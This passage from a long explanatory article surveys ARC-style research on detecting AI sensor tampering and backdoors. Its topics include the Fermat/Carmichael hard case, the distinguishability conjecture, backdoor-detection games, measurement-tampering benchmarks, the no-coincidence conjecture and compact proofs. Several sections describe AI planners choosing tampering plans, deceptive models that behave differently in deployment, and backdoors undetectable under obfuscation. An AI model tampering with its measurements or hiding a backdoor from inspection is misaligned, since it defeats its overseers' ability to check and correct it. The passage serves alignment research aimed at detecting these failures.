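A former ARC researcher doubts that any such rule can separate tampering from harmless novelty. He expects a false alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger cases. He concedes the disagreement is hard to settle without a working algorithm. He also discusses a later proposal, which relies on half-finished tampering leaving the sensors in conflict. If deleting some of the AI's actions makes one camera show a diamond and another an empty pedestal, the plan probably involves tampering. But if a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is honestly defending them, deleting half the defence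 also leaves the cameras in conflict.

### Primes and numbers that resemble them

All of these proposals assume there is an efficient discriminator, a fast procedure that identifies which mechanism produced an output. In 2022, Paul Christiano described his best candidate for a hard case, which comes from arithmetic.

The *Fermat test* checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, because if a prime p doesn't divide a, dividing aᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Most composite numbers fail for most choices of a.

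The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is composite but passes for every a. Subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide a. Whether or not they divide a, a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore by 561. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called *Carmichael numbers*. There are only 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes.

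Suppose that a predictor forecasts good footage exactly when a number passes the Fermat test. Primes correspond to a safe diamond, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. On random inputs, almost every number that passes is prime, so people form the concept "prime" to explain what they see. But if a planner searches for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every base a, the first one it finds is 561, a Carmichael number. Such a system could choose tampering plans even though no part of it represents the difference between tampering and safety.

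One reader replied that this is just a gap in the system's abilities, and that training on examples of tampering would close it. Christiano answered that the planner doesn't need such examples to cause harm. The predictor already forecasts correctly that 561 will pass, and the planner can keep generating candidates until one passes.

The *Miller–Rabin test*, a better test for primes, checks the steps leading to the answer. The code below is a common way to run the Fermat test, where `%` again gives the remainder.

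```
def fermat_test(a, n):
    y = 1
    for bit in binary_digits(n):    # from the first digit to the last
        y = y * y % n
        if bit == 1:
            y = y * a % n
    return y == a
```

With a = 2 and n = 561, the successive values of y are

2, 4, 16, 256, 359, 263, 166, 67, 1, 2.

The last value equals a, so 561 passes. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 and its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves remainder 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If n is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and n − 1, because n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) for any such root x, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is composite. For any odd composite number, a random choice of a shows that the number is composite with probability at least three quarters. After 20 independent choices, the chance of failing to detect it is below one in a trillion.

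### Deriving the better test from the weaker one

The Fermat test had already computed 67. The code above always passes through the powers that Miller–Rabin needs, so a short program that reads its execution trace can discriminate between the two mechanisms. In Demski's terms, the predictor usually has L-knowledge of compositeness at a low L, even though its output doesn't use it. This depends on how the predictor does the arithmetic. Another common method processes the binary digits of the exponent from last to first, and its trace for a = 2 and n = 561 contains neither 67 nor any other forbidden root. A discriminator would then have to redo some of the calculation.

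The discriminator is hard to find automatically. Someone who had the trace but didn't know the fact about square roots would have no reason to look for 67. People used the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when an efficient test without its flaw was first found. A general method for improving a predictor's test would have to rediscover that advance without being given any facts about numbers, which Christiano called "a tall order".

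He hoped for a recipe that picks out certain parts of the Fermat test and randomises them. He thought this most plausible for the *AKS test*, which replaces the number a with a + X and compares (a + X)ⁿ with aⁿ + Xⁿ. If such a recipe needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test, training might find the better test about as easily as the weaker one. Even then, this wouldn't be guaranteed, because gradient descent can find one of two equally short programs much more easily than the other.

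Christiano would let a method use a short string of advice along with the predictor's code, since somebody could have scrambled the code. The advice must be no harder to learn than the predictor. He reasons that if training can find a scrambled program, it should be able, with similar effort, to find the key that unscrambles it.

### The distinguishability conjecture

ARC's "plan A" at the time was the conjecture that an efficient discriminator exists for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms that can produce the same output. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of this conjecture is true and is enough to rule out sensor tampering.

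In its favour, he knew of no counterexample, and primality, the most threatening case, turned out to have good tests. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a program's output yet be undetectable to anyone inspecting the computation.

He first doubted the claim because it was about all programs. It therefore had consequences for number theory, physics simulations and neural networks, and few statements that broad are true. He also knew of calculations that show a structure exists without finding it. Suppose we want to assign workers to jobs, one each. We make a table with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and zero elsewhere, then compute its determinant. The determinant is almost certainly non-zero if a complete assignment exists, and zero if none does. For two workers, the formula ad − bc shows the possible assignments. For a thousand, the usual fast method produces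 a single number that doesn't show who should do which job.

The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence, since few people have looked and nobody has defined "distinct". Primes and Carmichael numbers show why the definition matters. A number n above 1 passes the Fermat test for every a exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. This explanation covers both primes and Carmichael numbers. The condition is trivial for a prime, whose only prime factor is n itself, whereas for 561 three separate divisibility conditions must hold. Somebody could count this as one mechanism or two, and a defender of the conjecture could dismiss any apparent counterexample by counting it as one. Christiano himself considered that he might have mischaracterised the case.

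ARC has studied a version of the problem in which "anomaly" is defined precisely. A fast system is trained to give the same answers as a slow system that people trust, and an anomaly is any input on which the two differ. ARC asks whether a detector can notice a difference without running the slow system. The former ARC researcher gives the example of a fast chess program and an exhaustive search of all continuations. The two often choose the same move, but he sees little hope of matching the program's activations to parts of a search that would take exponential time. Defining anomalies precisely therefore doesn't by itself provide a way to detect them.

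### If no discriminator exists

If the conjecture failed, it would affect much more than anomaly detection. Training penalties, such as those considered in the 2021 problem statement, are meant to give honest reporters the best score. If no efficient program can recognise tampering, gradient descent can't produce one, however well it would have scored. Interpretability can help when a discriminator exists but training doesn't reward finding it, though not when every procedure for separating the two mechanisms is too slow to run, even if somebody understands the network in some other sense. Christiano makes the same point about debate between AI systems, where the best planning method may still rely on an opaque predictor.

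These consequences apply in the worst case. Even if some pair of mechanisms is indistinguishable, tampering may be easier to distinguish from honest protection, and a strange counterexample from number theory might never matter to a developer. Christiano considered several ways to proceed if distinct mechanisms can't be told apart in general.

The simplest approach is to make sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier than fooling them. Suppose one random plan in a million protects the diamond and one in a trillion tampers undetectably. A planner that draws plans at random until one looks good will then choose tampering about once in a million runs. AI systems could help to build redundant sensors and search the recordings for anything suspicious, and the owners could reject every doubtful case. However, the predictor may represent a "sensor reading" as whatever ends up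 in a file in some data centre, and someone who takes over the data centre can change that file however good the cameras are. Christiano also disliked the idea of a world in which only the balance of physical power kept the most capable systems from tampering.

A planner that searches cleverly may raise the chance of tampering far above one in a trillion. Christiano's second fallback is to harden the sensors until nobody can fool them by accident, and then argue that a search that succeeds in fooling them must be aiming to. The component that proposes plans might then contain a detectable difference between trying to tamper and trying to do the task, even if the predictor doesn't. This idea has some appeal because the primality example doesn't easily carry over to it. But Christiano saw no proof of it, and a component that proposes successful plans may not distinguish between ways of succeeding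 any more than the predictor does. A plan can also involve building or hiring another agent to do the tampering. Christiano thought this case might be manageable, since that agent would itself have to try to tamper.

Hardening seems the more useful of the two for current systems because engineers can test it. Neither comes close to the worst-case guarantee ARC sought.

### Detecting a backdoor when it fires

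A *backdoor* is a change that makes a model misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. It provides two mechanisms whose difference is known by construction. Earlier work had shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient inspection of the model alone. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study a defender who also receives the input in question. They define a game:

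1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from a known class, with outputs 0 and 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the class, which differs from f on x\* and on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

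The defender sees the full description of the function and can evaluate it on further random inputs. The trigger x\* must be drawn at random after the attacker chooses f. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already behaves oddly at x\* and remove the oddity, and the defender could not tell the clean function from the altered one.

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "output 1 if x > θ" have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0. If the class has VC dimension d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

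max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor.

The defender does this by learning from random samples. It evaluates the function it received on a random sample of inputs, uses the results to predict what a typical function in the class would output on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual output, it reports a backdoor. Samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs usually miss the few inputs where f and f\* differ, so the predictions reflect f. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning with enough repetitions.

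Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game, unlike in random testing, where rare failures are the hardest to find. This is because the defender doesn't have to find the trigger, and a function that makes an exception for very few inputs is unusual within its class. But the VC dimension of a deep ReLU network is typically at least its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, the guarantee applies only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

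The general learning method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is *efficiently PAC learnable*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it to any desired accuracy from random examples. Defence can also be easier than learning, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function, because some classes there are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The paper gives no natural class that is proven to have both properties.

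A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer, and a defender can protect it from backdoors without using learning. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions in a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints. A backdoor that changes very few outputs needs a long series of questions in either the original or the altered tree, and a long series is unlikely in the original. The defender can therefore count the questions asked about the given input and raise an alarm if there are too many. The paper calls this defence *mechanistic* because it uses the way the tree reached its output and never runs the tree on another input.

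The same idea is hard to apply to logical formulas. A defender could look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input even though each of its gates receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula exposes the rare event, but the defender has to know how to rewrite it.

Efficient detection fails for general programs under two assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation, the strong form of scrambling introduced earlier, can be done efficiently. Under these assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that for every polynomial-time defender, there is an attacker using polynomial-size circuits against whom the defender does not do noticeably better than guessing,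 even when the backdoor changes the output on only one input. Most cryptographers accept the first assumption, and in 2021 researchers derived the second from well-studied assumptions.

This result doesn't refute the distinguishability conjecture in the form Christiano wanted, because the defender gets no advice. Detection would be easy with the secret key that the attacker used to build the circuit. Developers who train a model have its whole training history, which might serve as the key. According to the paper, ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular construction, but it is much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense.

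The analogy with deceptive AI systems also has a flaw that favours the defender. A system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards doesn't need a strategy that works for a random trigger, because it may react to whatever distinguishes deployment from training. A defence that learns a "normal" version of the model is doubtful here, since similar learning produced the deceptive model. Mechanistic defences seem more promising, but the paper's only natural example of one is for decision trees.

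### Measured results on tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets that imitate the vault problem. Each example has several measurements and a true answer that is hidden during training. The measurements always match the truth in a trusted part of the data, but in the untrusted part they are sometimes all positive when the truth is negative.

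| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | three print statements about a Python list | whether the list still holds the diamond | four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's forecasts of three audits | whether an AI in the story meets its profit target | three techniques beat the baselines but stay far from perfect |
| Text properties | three questions about a revised text | whether a certain condition triggered the revision | two techniques beat the baselines |
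| Function correctness | results of test cases | whether a program is correct | baselines do better than most special techniques |

In the diamond dataset, for example, the code may remove the diamond and overwrite the function that prints the vault's contents. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector without using the true answers. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one, so random guessing scores 50%.

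One technique trained a probe to detect tampering, using examples whose measurements contradicted each other, since such contradictions often result from failed tampering. It worked best on the stories. Just training on the trusted data sometimes did worse than guessing on the stories, because what the model learned from honest cases led to wrong predictions on dishonest ones.

Roger and colleagues trained a detector with the true answers to set a ceiling on performance. It was almost perfect on the stories, so the information was available to the model and the other techniques failed to extract it. According to the paper's text, none of the four techniques came close to the ceiling on the diamond data, but according to a summary table, they did. Even the ceiling was low for function correctness, where the models struggled to predict which tests a program would pass, so poor detection there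 is weak evidence about whether mechanisms are distinguishable.

These tests are easier than the vault because the researchers planted the tampering and could score the results. But they are also harder because two of the datasets contain no cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence behind, although a failed attempt at real tampering might.

In 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a wide range of detectors on quirky models with the "Alice" and "Bob" personas described earlier. EleutherAI, the research group that built the original quirky models, treats detecting "Bob"-like behaviour as an instance of the same problem. The detectors learned the model's usual internal activity in a training environment and flagged test cases where the activity differed substantially. Some separated the two kinds of behaviour very well on particular tasks, but none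 worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* concludes that the method may be useful where mistakes do little harm but isn't ready for high-stakes use, which would include the vault.

### ARC's work in 2026

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) devoted about a third of its research to anomaly detection and the rest to defining and finding explanations. In December 2024 ARC still said the purpose of its work on explanations was to detect anomalous behaviour on new inputs. By June 2026 it described its current work as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output.

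The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that earlier public accounts of its research omit much of what is now central, including the *Matching Sampling Principle*. This is roughly the idea that analysing a network's weights should predict its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs for the same amount of computation. The center has also opened a public contest to improve such estimates for networks with random weights. These problems are more concrete than anomaly detection, since anyone can compare an estimate with the true average. They are also much less like the vault example, because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything that could be concealed.

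Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of what causes an observed pattern, but he says ARC has done little on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck. He is confident that explanations exist, a belief close to the no-coincidence conjecture, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks a failure might become clear within 6 to 12 months.

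## Short explanations that a verifier can check

A verifier that cannot establish on its own that a reporter is right on every plan might still be able to confirm it with a hint. For the unsatisfiable four-clause formula discussed earlier, the hint was a short argument that the clauses contradict each other, which made the table unnecessary. If every reporter that tracks its target had a short enough hint, developers could supply the hint along with the reporter, and anyone could check it in polynomial time. Such a hint would be a certificate for a coNP question, and there is strong reason to doubt that such certificates always exist.

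### What certificates for everything would imply

Suppose a fast verifier accepted a short certificate for every reporter that tracks, and accepted no certificate for a reporter that fails. Deciding whether a reporter tracks would then be in NP. This problem is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP would be in NP too. For example, we could certify that a formula is unsatisfiable by building a reporter that fails exactly on the assignments that satisfy the formula, then giving a certificate that this reporter tracks. Swapping "yes" and "no" answers gives the reverse inclusion, so NP would equal coNP.

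Most theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that the two are equal exactly when some proof system has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. Richer systems help with particular formulas. For example, standard solvers fail to refute the claim that 51 pigeons fit into 50 holes, one per hole, but a system that can count refutes it in a few lines. Nobody has found a system that gives short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. Short certificates that are always available and never wrong therefore probably don't exist.

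### The no-coincidence conjecture

In February 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, written by Eric Neyman, proposed relaxing the second condition. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

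The formal version concerns *reversible circuits*. Every gate in such a circuit maps its possible inputs one-to-one onto its possible outputs, so the whole circuit can run backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. (This P has nothing to do with the complexity class P.) The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

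- for every C with P(C) true, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

For concreteness, ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one maps on three bits.

P(C) resembles tracking because it is a claim about exponentially many inputs that a single input can refute. To see why it is surprising, treat C as a random shuffling of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also does. On average 2ⁿ inputs therefore violate P(C), and the chance that none does is about

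(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet random tests are a poor way to find violations, since only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs is a violation, or about one in 10³⁰ at n = 100.

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, explains that the property had to be so unlikely that no circuit would have it by chance. An n of 10 is too small, because there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the suggested size, and even with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for each, very many would have the property by chance. At n = 20 there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and the probability for each is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰.

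Some circuits of every size satisfy P(C) for reasons that are easy to state. For example, a circuit can invert every bit. More generally, a circuit satisfies P(C) if it keeps its last bit separate from the others and flips it an odd number of times. One gate in 35 keeps a given wire separate, so at n = 10 about one random circuit in 10¹⁵⁵ has this structure. That is 10²⁹⁰ times the rate at which random circuits would be expected to satisfy P(C) by chance. The advice string could name the wire, and V could check its gates one by one. This fits ARC's experiments on small circuits, in which randomly chosen examples that satisfied P(C) had obvious structure.

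ARC rejected simpler versions before settling on this one. The first used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could check these without advice by trying a few random inputs, and many natural kinds of random circuit are constant anyway. The next used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer worked, but these random circuits still didn't behave like random functions. The choice of gates matters for reversible circuits too. If every gate were a Toffoli gate, which flips one bit when two others are 1, the all-zeros input would always give the all-zeros output, so P(C) would never hold.

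### Why 99% is weaker than 100%

If V had to reject every circuit for which P(C) is false, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The proof turns an ordinary circuit C with n input bits and one output bit into a reversible circuit C′ that reads three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. C′ leaves all three unchanged if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. An input with z all zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. P(C′) is therefore true exactly when C is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote says "satisfiable", a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

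ARC's researchers also expect that NP ≠ coNP, and their conjecture is compatible with this because V may make some mistakes. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits don't affect whether an input violates P(C), so only 2ⁿ cases matter, and on average one of them is a violation. P(C) holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. An exact verifier would have to distinguish the circuits that satisfy P(C) from the rest. V can accept all circuits of this kind, with advice that points out the untouched bits, because hardly any random circuit has n untouched bits.

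An accepted certificate would therefore show only that a circuit has a structure that might make P(C) true. Somebody could deliberately submit one of the other 63%, for which P(C) is false. V would be complete, but it would be sound only for most random circuits, and that guarantee would not cover a trained reporter, which is not a random circuit.

### Arguments for and against

In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman wrote that "many theoretical computer scientists think our conjecture is false". He called 99% a "lazy" way to avoid specifying how the error should depend on n or on the length of the advice. He suspected that 99% could be replaced with all but an exponentially small share of random circuits.

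One critic cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Hilton replied that π need not be a proof. The critic then cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that many facts have no explanation shorter than working them out. Hilton answered by distinguishing outrageous coincidences from ordinary ones. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about 10 will be true for no reason. The principle concerns only coincidences too unlikely for this kind of selection to explain.

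This answers the objection about proofs, but V must still be one fixed program that recognises every kind of structure that could make P(C) true, including kinds nobody has discovered. The conjecture gives no method for building such a program. The evidence from small circuits is also limited, since their structure may be easy to recognise only because they are small.

Scrambling a circuit doesn't by itself produce a counterexample. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues study how to hide a reversible circuit's structure through many small random rewrites that preserve its function. Even if the result looks random to any efficient inspector, as long as there are not too many rewrites, the advice string could list them and V could undo them.

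Refuting the conjecture with an explicit family of circuits is also hard, because if a single proof shows that every circuit in the family satisfies P(C), V can accept that proof as advice. An indirect argument could still refute the conjecture by showing that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit. But such an argument would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. If NP equalled coNP, an exact verifier would exist, and since P(C) is rare, it would satisfy the conjecture. A proof of the conjecture may be equally hard to find. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out a circuit that satisfies P(C) by luck.

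ARC did prove a no-coincidence principle in a simpler setting. Take three groups of n vertices and connect each pair from different groups with probability about 1/√n. With n = 10,000, we expect around a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. A graph with far more than n^1.75 triangles, which is 10 million here, is an outrageous coincidence. ARC showed that every such graph, once n is large enough, has a certificate that a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of edges, while almost no random graph has one. (With polynomial time, the verifier could just count the triangles.)

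We can see this by writing the edges between two groups as a table of zeros and ones. If there are more triangles than expected, then either some vertices have an unusual number of edges, which is easy to check by counting, or there is a list of weights that the table amplifies more than a random table would. That list can serve as the certificate. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons and to the permanent, a relative of the determinant that is #P-hard to compute. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle and moved on to circuits.

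### Raising the 99%

A reader of ARC's post tried to strengthen the conjecture by applying V to its own mistakes. C is a false positive if V accepts it with some advice although P(C) is false. The advice and an input that violates P(C) together form a short certificate that C is a false positive, so recognising false positives is an NP problem. Since deciding whether P(C) is false is NP-complete, there is a fast translation f such that P(f(C)) is false exactly when C is a false positive.

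The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts advice for both C and f(C). If P(C) is true, C is not a false positive, so P(f(C)) is also true and valid advice exists for both. If C is a false positive, P(f(C)) is false, and V may reject f(C). If V rejects at least a fraction δ of these translated circuits, each round multiplies the share of false positives by at most 1 − δ. With δ = ½, ten rounds reduce it from 1% to about 0.001%.

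The argument works only if δ stays above some fixed positive number in every round. Hilton found the strengthened conjecture plausible but saw no reason to believe this assumption. The translated circuits come from a systematic construction and may look nothing like random ones, so V might accept them all. The running time also grows quickly. If each translation squares the circuit's size, ten rounds multiply the exponent by 1,024.

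### Neural networks in place of circuits

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a version of the conjecture closer to machine learning in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that a deep network has this property exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

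The tanh function qualifies, but ReLU doesn't because its output is never negative. With ReLU, two inputs that start with correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 after one nonlinear layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU's output fixes this. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the remaining dependence in networks is polynomially small, whereas in reversible circuits it is exponentially small. A stronger result for networks may require exponential width.

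Their conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. As worded, this property isn't rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so on average exactly one does. If the outputs are nearly independent, none does in about 37% of networks. V would have to accept advice for all of those networks, so it could not reject 99% of random ones. A simple repair is to consider only the first n/2 outputs. The average number of inputs that make all of these negative is then 2^(n/2), and the chance that none does is about e^(−2^(n/2)).

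Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They suggest that if the original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models. This doesn't follow, because the conjecture fails if every verifier misses some circuits, and those circuits might be so rare that training never produces them.

As of October 2026 the original conjecture appears to be open, and ARC has not replaced its wording. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and was no longer working on it directly by the time of publication. ARC says that if someone refuted the conjecture for a reason that really concerned explanations, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

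### Estimating without proving

The calculation that gave e^(−2ⁿ) is a *heuristic argument*. In such an argument, we estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent, and revise the estimate when someone points out a connection between them. ARC described this approach in a 2022 paper on "the presumption of independence".

The three-clause formula from the reduction to reporters gives a small example:

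f = (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or c)

Each clause is true on three quarters of the eight inputs. If the clauses were independent, f would be true on 8 × (3/4)³ = 3.375 inputs. But the clauses share variables. The *covariance* of two clauses is the probability that both are true minus the product of their separate probabilities. It is −1/16 for the first and second clauses, −1/16 for the first and third, and +1/16 for the second and third. The corrected estimate is

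8 × [(3/4)³ + (3/4) × (−1/16 − 1/16 + 1/16)] = 3,

which is the right answer.

Adding the clause "and not c" makes the formula unsatisfiable, so the true number of satisfying inputs is zero. The same method, without corrections for connections among three or more clauses, now estimates 1.7 under independence and 0.5 after correcting for pairs. In the earlier construction, the satisfying inputs are the ones on which the reporter fails. A heuristic argument can therefore show that the reporter probably fails on few inputs, but an estimate of 0.5 doesn't confirm that it never fails.

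Nobody has settled what makes a good heuristic explanation. One proposal, *surprise accounting*, adds the bits of surprise in an explanation's assumptions to the surprise that remains once we accept them. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines "full understanding" of a model as an explanation whose total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. But the count depends on what one takes as a typical circuit or network, and Hilton says this problem is unresolved. He also thinks ARC spent too much effort on detailed requirements for heuristic estimates before tying them to applications.

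### Estimates from weights

The Alignment Research Center has since made most progress on the more measurable goal of outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any input.

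The method extends the formula calculation above. It tracks *cumulants*, which include averages, covariances and measures of how three or more neurons vary together. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes these numbers. It ignores cumulants above a chosen order K. A higher K gives a better estimate but requires more computation.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε. In a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 runs, each with around 330,000 multiplications. For width n and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, their algorithms beat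 sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations.

The advantage is larger for the rare events that random tests usually miss. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%, using about as many operations as N random samples. Hilton reports in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the center's earlier methods for rare outputs also beat plain sampling, but did worse than methods that search for inputs likely to produce the event.

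The algorithms are often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not optimised them for hardware. They also scale worse with depth. Training is a larger problem, because it can make particular high-order connections important, whereas ignoring such connections does little harm in a random network. The algorithm cannot identify which connections matter, so ARC hopes to supply this information as advice, updated after each training step. ARC says that matching sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

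### Strict proofs about a small transformer

Heuristic estimates can be wrong, so some researchers instead use explanations to shorten ordinary proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had 8,320 parameters and one attention head, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

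The researchers first worked out how a model does the task. The model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number's size, so it attends mostly to the largest number. It then copies what it attends to. To turn this description into a guarantee, the researchers wrote programs that compute a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and proved that the bound holds for any weights. The length of a proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

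| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 64⁴ inputs | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking triples | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path matrices | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |
| The same simplifications with a cruder bound on the remainder | 2²² (4 million) | 0.0003% |

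The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Even shorter proofs lose far more because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. These mostly cancel or do little harm, but a proof must allow for the worst possible combination unless it rules that out. Gross and colleagues call these irregularities "structureless" errors and identify their accumulation as a key obstacle. A heuristic argument could treat them as independent noise and give a much better estimate, but without a guarantee.

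*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation. A verifier receives the weights and the explanation, and a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. The paper lists follow-up work by Wu and others in 2024 and Jaburi and others in 2025. The method objectively tests whether an explanation captures what a network does, but the network in the original demonstration was tiny compared with a language model, and even there the shortest proofs gave weak bounds.

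### From an explained behaviour to a verified report

An average accuracy of 95.31% allows about 787,000 errors among the 16.8 million possible inputs, whereas tracking allows none. When all inputs in a finite domain D are equally likely, a proved accuracy above 1 − 1/|D| excludes every error, because a single error would lower the accuracy to 1 − 1/|D|. The compact proofs fall far short of this threshold, and for a realistic domain the bound would have to be extremely close to 1. A heuristic estimate can be extremely small without excluding errors.

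Both methods also need a formal definition of success. For the transformers, the right answer is the largest of four numbers, which is easy to compute. The right answer for a reporter is the target variable v. If someone specified v as a quantity in the predictor's computation, a compact proof could bound how often r = v, and a heuristic estimate could account for failures too rare to find by sampling. But if v is also fast to compute, developers could output it directly.

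The remaining step is to show that some internal quantity represents the diamond rather than what the camera shows. ARC's explanations might help by showing what a quantity does in the predictor. In the toy vault, an explanation of the image would include z on inputs without a photograph, since z determines the image there. But ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations, so a verified explanation of a large network could contain z without a label saying what z represents. ARC intends to use such explanations for anomaly detection, which doesn't require that label. No theorem or experiment described here provides the label, which a verified answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" would need.

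## Letting an untrusted system prove its answers

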